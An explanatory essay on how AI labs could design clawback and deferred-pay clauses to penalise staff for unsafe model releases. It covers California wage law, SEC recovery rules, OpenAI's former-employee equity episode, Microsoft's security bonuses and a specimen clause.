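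No AI lab appears to have published a policy of cancelling or recovering pay after a dangerous release, so anyone drafting such a clause would have to adapt rules from finance and employment law.

### Whom the clause covers

The narrowest clause would cover only the executives who approve releases. They have the authority to stop a release and usually the most money to lose, and a lab can enforce a rule against ten people more easily than against a thousand. But an executive may not know about a defect that an engineer has noticed. The broadest clause would cover everyone who worked on the model. That avoids arguments about whose change caused the failure, but it also takes money from people who had no say in the release.

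A compromise is to cover people according to their part in the decision: those who approve a release, those who can block it, and those who sign the test results that the others rely on. The lab can record their names when the decision is made. Some engineers will then try to avoid signing anything, so the lab may have to pay them extra to sign or make signing part of the job. Managers who delegate these tasks should still be covered. The US Justice Department encourages companies to consider recovering pay from people who oversaw wrongdoing as well as those who committed it, according to Arnold & Porter's *How Updated DOJ Guidance on Compensation Clawbacks Intersects With the World of Employment Law* (2023), which adds that doing so is not easy.

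Safety evaluators need different treatment, and it makes sense to penalise them only for falsifying or withholding results. If they lost pay whenever a model they had passed did harm, and gained nothing when a good model went ahead, they would do best to object to every release, and executives would soon learn to ignore them.

### Which pay an employer can withhold in California

Many AI researchers work in California, where employers have much more freedom to withhold pay than to take it back. Section 221 of the state's Labor Code, reproduced in Justia's *CA Labor Code § 221* (2024), makes it unlawful to "collect or receive from an employee any part of wages theretofore paid". In *Schachter v. Citigroup, Inc* (2009), the California Supreme Court counted bonuses, profit shares and restricted stock as wages. Ethisphere's *Reacting to DOJ Emphasis on Compensation Clawbacks* explains that a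 clawback is easier to enforce in New York if the bonus is wholly discretionary or depends on the success of the whole business, because it then does not count as wages.

California employers can instead set conditions that employees must meet before they earn incentive pay, as the Schachter case shows. David Schachter, a stockbroker, chose to take 5% of his 1995 pay in company shares at a 25% discount. He agreed to forfeit both the shares and the pay he had given up for them if he resigned within two years of receiving them. He resigned in March 1996, lost 82 shares, and sued. The court ruled for the company. It held that an employee earns incentive pay only by meeting its conditions, and that the company owed Schachter nothing because he had not met his.

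By the same reasoning, a lab could probably make part of a bonus conditional on five years without a finding of misconduct, though this goes further than the ruling did. Schachter had joined the scheme voluntarily, and its condition was that he stay in his job, which was up to him. A court might be less sympathetic to a condition that staff could not refuse and that depended on events outside their control. The court noted that an employee dismissed without good cause may be entitled to at least a proportionate share of a promised bonus.

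Other California rules suggest that a condition about the employee's own behaviour would be safer. Employers generally cannot charge staff for ordinary business losses, but Shouse Law's *Labor Code 221* lists an exception for losses that an employee causes through dishonesty, a wilful act or gross negligence. Seyfarth's *Cal-Peculiarities* (2024) cites a federal appeals court that allowed deductions from commissions when the employee had agreed to them and they related to that employee's sales rather than the firm's general expenses.

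A newer California law, AB 692, restricts contracts that make workers repay money when they leave. An employer can reclaim a signing bonus for at most two years, and only from someone who resigns or is dismissed for misconduct. Mayer Brown's *A Deeper Dive Into California’s New Limitations on “Stay or Pay” Clauses* (2026) argues that the law was not meant to stop employers from cancelling pay they have not yet handed over. Rosenquist's *California's TRAP Reset* explains that an amendment, which became law on 30 September (LegiScan, *CA AB1697*, 2026), limits the restrictions to contracts made from 1 January 2027 and exempts recruitment and retention payments to brokers, investment advisers and insurance sellers. The exemption does not cover AI labs. A clause that applied equally to people who stayed and people who left would probably fall outside the restrictions, but one that demanded repayment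 on dismissal might not.

These points favour malus over clawback. The lab would hold back part of each new award and leave shares that staff already own untouched. It would also have to fix the payment dates at the start. Mayer Brown warns that a deferral scheme that breaks the federal tax rules can cost the employee an immediate tax bill, a 20% penalty and interest.

The lab must then decide which asset to hold the deferred pay in. Its own shares are the cheapest choice, but they give staff a reason to keep quiet about defects. An index fund doesn't, but the lab needs cash to buy it.

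### Harm or conduct as the trigger

A clause can take effect when a model does serious harm, or when somebody breaks a safety rule.

| | Harm trigger | Conduct trigger |
|---|---|---|
| Example | A model causes more than $1 billion of damage | Someone skips a required test or conceals a result |
| When the employer can act | After the failure surfaces | As soon as it discovers the breach |
| Careful developer with bad luck | Loses pay | Keeps pay |
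| Danger that no rule anticipated | Covered | Usually missed |
| Easiest way to avoid the penalty | Hide the harm or dispute its cause | Follow the rules without looking hard for danger |

A conduct trigger can deter much more strongly than a harm trigger, because a breach is more likely to be caught than to cause a disaster. Under a harm trigger, the developer with a $1 million bonus and a four-year holding period would lose only about $8,300 on average by skipping the extra safety tests. Under a conduct trigger, the same developer would lose $200,000 on average if auditors checked one release in five and always noticed a missing test.

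An auditor can only notice that a test is missing if somebody thought to require it. OpenAI's launch process for the GPT-4o update, for example, did not include a sycophancy test, so an auditor checking for skipped tests would not have noticed the gap. Staff who know which tests count will also be tempted to do only those well. If the people who write the list have to follow it themselves, they may keep it short. An outside evaluator with the power to add tests would help, as would a duty to follow up specific warnings, even when no test exists for them.

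The two triggers work better together. Severe harm could delay payment and start an investigation, and who loses money could then depend on what the investigators find about people's conduct. This would keep the broad reach of a harm trigger without penalizing people who had done their jobs properly.

Drafters would still have to specify how much fault triggers a clawback. If gross negligence counted, such as ignoring a written warning, developers would be less tempted to avoid looking for dangers. US law on company accounts offers two precedents. An older provision makes a chief executive and finance chief repay bonuses when misconduct led to false accounts, while a 2022 rule requires no misconduct.

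The case for the no-fault approach is that recovery corrects a payment instead of punishing anyone. An executive who received a bonus because of false profits would not have earned it if the accounts had been right. By analogy, the executives who approved a disastrous model might have to give up their bonus for that release, since the company would not have paid it if it had known about the defect. The argument is much weaker for an engineer's ordinary pay, which rewards a year's work on many things.

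### Why the US recovery rule would not apply

The SEC's *Listing Standards for Recovery of Erroneously Awarded Compensation* (2022) introduced Rule 10D-1. Under this rule, a listed company that has to correct its accounts must recover the excess incentive pay that current and former executive officers received over the previous three financial years. For example, an executive who received $10 million based on the reported profits, but would have received $6 million based on the correct ones, has to return $4 million.

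A dangerous AI release would not trigger this process directly, though it might do so indirectly if, say, the company had left a known legal liability out of its accounts. Even then, the rule would cover only executive officers, and only the pay that depended on the faulty figures. The engineers who built the model and the evaluators who tested it would keep all their pay.

The rule applies to Alphabet, Meta and Microsoft, and has applied to Anthropic since its listing in November 2026. Listed companies must file their recovery policies with their annual reports, and the SEC allows them to adopt wider policies, as many do. Pearl Meyer's *Designing and Implementing Executive Compensation Clawbacks* describes a common arrangement in which a second policy lets directors decide whether to recover pay in other situations. A lab could easily add dangerous releases to such a policy, but its directors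 could still decide not to recover the pay.

It is also uncertain whether the federal rule overrides California's wage law. *Claw Backs And Preemption* raises the question of whether a stock exchange's listing rules can override Section 221, and Littler notes that the SEC gave little attention to state wage laws. A clawback that a lab adopts by choice is even more open to legal challenge, because no federal rule requires it.

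Outsiders may soon find it harder to check how listed labs pay their leaders. In November 2026 the SEC (2026) proposed that companies report the pay of two top executives, usually the chief executive and finance chief, instead of five or more. A listed lab might then not have to disclose whether its head of research had any pay at risk. Morrison Foerster's *SEC Proposes Executive and Director Compensation Disclosure Reforms* (2026) estimates that if the SEC adopted the proposal in 2027, most companies would first have to follow it in 2029.

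### Who decides, and how long they have

Directors who hoped to profit from a release are poor judges of whether their staff took too much risk, and managers are worse because they may have given the orders. The SEC deliberately left directors little discretion under Rule 10D-1, which lets them forgo recovery in only a few cases, such as when paying outsiders to enforce it would cost more than the company would get back. That approach suits accounting corrections, where a formula gives the amount, but deciding whether an engineer should have taken a warning more seriously requires judgment.

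A panel of outsiders paid fixed fees would be more credible, especially if it had to hear the employee and publish its reasons. The lab should also not profit from the decision. If the lab kept the cancelled pay, it would have a reason to blame its staff after every accident, so the money might go to victims instead. The clause would also need to forbid the lab to reimburse people who lose pay, as the text of Rule 10D-1, reproduced by PwC, does for executives.

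The holding period has to be long enough to catch slow failures, but not so long that staff refuse it or owners stop paying for care. Five years is defensible, but only a guess. If failures took an average of five years to surface, a five-year holding period would catch 63% of them. If the lab instead paid the award in five yearly instalments, on average only 43% of it would still be unpaid, and so cancellable, when a failure surfaced.

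The clawback period should start when the lab first puts a model to serious use, even if only its own staff can use it, so that the clause covers cases like the Hugging Face break-in.

### Reasons to hide a failure or leave

A badly written clause could make staff less likely to report a danger. Suppose an engineer has $2 million at risk under a harm trigger that also counts any severe defect the lab discovers. Three years into a five-year holding period, she finds such a defect in a model already in use. If she reports it, she loses the $2 million. If she says nothing, the defect has about a one-in-three chance of surfacing in the remaining two years, so her expected loss is about $660,000, over $1.3 million less than if she reports it.

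Letting people keep their pay if they report promptly reverses this. Reporting then costs her nothing, while staying silent still costs her $660,000. The protection must exclude anyone who hid the defect before release. Otherwise, staff could launch a model they knew was dangerous, take credit for it and report the defect the next day without losing pay. The protection also gives an engineer who suspects a problem no reason to investigate, which is another reason to penalise people for ignoring warnings.

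Staff may also move to a lab that has no such clause. Some departures might be useful, since careless people expect to lose more under the clause than careful ones do. But a brilliant and careful researcher may also leave because she dislikes having strangers judge her work five years later. The lab can reduce the problem by paying investment returns on the money it holds and by letting people who leave collect it on the normal date. A competitor that badly wants a researcher might well still promise to make up any loss, and the lab cannot prevent that.

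### OpenAI's power over former employees' shares

The power to cancel pay can also silence the people most likely to warn of a danger. In May 2024, the journalist Kelsey Piper reported in Vox that OpenAI had asked departing staff to sign agreements not to criticise the company. Those who refused to sign, or who signed and broke the agreement, could lose equity that had already vested, which for many of them was worth millions of dollars. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who had lost confidence that OpenAI would behave responsibly, left without signing. He said the equity he expected to lose made up about 85% of his family's net worth.

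Altman replied that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity and would not do so. He said he had not known of the provision and was embarrassed by it. Piper then published company documents that gave OpenAI the power to cancel equity and had been signed by senior executives, including Altman. OpenAI told former staff that it would not cancel their vested equity whether or not they had signed. It also removed the ban on criticism from its standard exit papers and released most former employees from bans they had already accepted.

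OpenAI appears never to have used the power, but that is little comfort because such a threat works best when nobody has to carry it out. Outsiders cannot know how many people signed and stayed silent. The provision did not depend on whether an employee had built a safe model.

The episode makes it harder for any lab to introduce a safety clawback, because staff have good reason to suspect the motive. It also suggests that the clause should not include a general power to cancel pay for "harming the company", which would cover a whistleblower as well as someone who had falsified a test. A short, closed list of offences would be safer, with an explicit statement that criticism is not one of them.

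### Pay tied to security at Microsoft

Microsoft has tied executives' pay to cybersecurity, a related kind of safety. In 2023, Chinese hackers broke into email accounts that it hosted for US officials. A government review board concluded the following spring that the company could have prevented the intrusion and that its security culture was inadequate. Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, told Congress in June 2024 that cybersecurity would determine one-third of the individual-performance part of each senior executive's annual bonus.

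This is a conduct trigger of a sort, since the board assesses the executives' work on security instead of waiting for the next break-in. It shows that a large technology company can include such a measure in its pay scheme without losing its leadership. But the assessment is annual, so an executive could be rated well and keep the money even if a hidden weakness from that year emerged later.

The amounts are also small beside the rest of an executive's pay. Satya Nadella, the chief executive, asked the board to reduce his cash bonus for the year to June 2024 because of the security failures. The board roughly halved it, to $5.2 million, but his total pay still rose to about $79 million, mostly in shares. A lab that copied the scheme for model safety would probably draw its executives' attention to safety, which has some value. But the money at stake would give them little further reason to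 delay a profitable release.

### Paying risk evaluators in cash

Labs could avoid part of the problem by changing how they pay the people who judge whether a model is safe. If these evaluators receive much of their pay in shares, they stand to lose a lot of money by recommending that the company stop or delay an important release. One proposal that has circulated among AI safety researchers is to pay evaluators entirely in cash. Unlike a clawback, this would remove a bad incentive before the release, and nobody would have to assign blame later.

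Paying evaluators in cash instead of shares need not cost much. If a lab with 100 evaluators replaced $600,000 of each one's yearly shares with cash, it would need $60 million a year. That would have been about 0.13% of Anthropic's revenue when it was running at $47 billion a year.

The main argument for letting evaluators hold shares is that it makes their warnings more convincing. Colleagues may take a warning more seriously from someone who will lose $5 million by giving it. They may also see an evaluator on a different pay scheme as an outsider and listen less. Neither point would matter in a well-run lab, which would have decided beforehand how to respond to each test result, but few labs are likely to be that disciplined, so the argument has some merit. It still seems unwise to make honesty cost evaluators money so that others will find it persuasive, particularly as some evaluators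 will withhold warnings to avoid the loss.

Paying evaluators in cash also has a drawback, because they have less to lose if a model ruins the company. A modest deferred bonus that depended on honest reporting, not on the share price, could partly correct this.

Others have suggested paying evaluators nothing until events prove them right and then giving them a huge prize. Few capable people could afford to work that way, and those who could might be living on money from someone with a stake in what they conclude. A prize also cannot reward a warning that the company acts on, because the disaster that would have proved it right never happens.

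The lab would also have to define who counts as an evaluator. An engineer who moves into the job may already own tens of millions of dollars in shares, and a cash salary would not change what she stands to lose. She would have to sell the shares or stay out of decisions that could affect their price.

### A specimen clause

A lab that accepted these arguments might write something like the following. The figures are illustrative, and a lawyer would need many more words.

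1. This clause applies to you if you approve the release or internal use of a model, have the power to block it, or sign a safety result that the approvers rely on.
2. We will put half of each year's bonus and share award into an index fund for five years. You earn that half, with any gains, only if you meet the conditions below until the five years end. Leaving the company does not change this.
3. You lose everything we still hold, whichever year it comes from, if you hide a serious danger, falsify or skip a required test, or ignore a specific written warning that your job required you to pursue.
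4. If you are an executive and a model you approved causes more than $1 billion of damage within five years, you lose what we still hold from that year's award, even if you did nothing wrong.
5. After a severe incident, we may delay payment for up to a year while a panel of outsiders investigates. Only the panel can cancel your pay. It must hear you first and publish its reasons. We may not overrule it or make up your loss.
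6. You cannot lose pay for opposing a release, criticising the company or taking a concern to the authorities. If you report a danger within 14 days of discovering it and before it causes severe harm, you keep your pay, unless you had helped to hide it.
7. Any pay you lose goes to people the model has harmed or, if there are none, to safety research.

Suppose an engineer receives $2 million a year in bonuses and shares. After five years, the company holds about $5 million of her pay, before any gains. During testing, she finds that a new model can help attackers shut down hospital computers, and she leaves this out of her report. Two years after the release, such an attack happens. The panel compares the test logs with the report and cancels the $5 million. If she had reported the danger, she would have lost nothing. The panel needs the logs to make this decision, so the company would have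 to keep them for at least five years where she could not alter them.

The clause treats an honest mistake differently. If the engineer ran every required test and reported the results accurately, but the attackers used a method nobody had foreseen, she would keep her pay, though it could be delayed by up to a year. An executive who had approved the model and received a $10 million award that year would lose the $5 million the company still held. The case would be harder if a tester had said, as some did about GPT-4o, that the model "felt" slightly off. The panel would probably not count that as a specific warning. This protects staff from being judged in hindsight, but it also lets them ignore a vague hint that turns out to be right.

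The clause is weakest against a failure that surfaces more than eight years after release. If failures took five years on average to appear, about one in five would take longer than eight. By then the executive's no-fault penalty would have expired. If the engineer had concealed the danger and still worked at the lab, the lab would hold her latest five years of deferred pay, and the panel could cancel it. But if she had left within three years of the release, she would already have received everything, so an engineer who conceals a danger has a good reason to resign early. The lab could add a promise to repay the money if anyone proved concealment within ten years. California's exception for dishonest acts might make that promise enforceable, but the lab would have to sue a former employee and prove what she had known eight years earlier.
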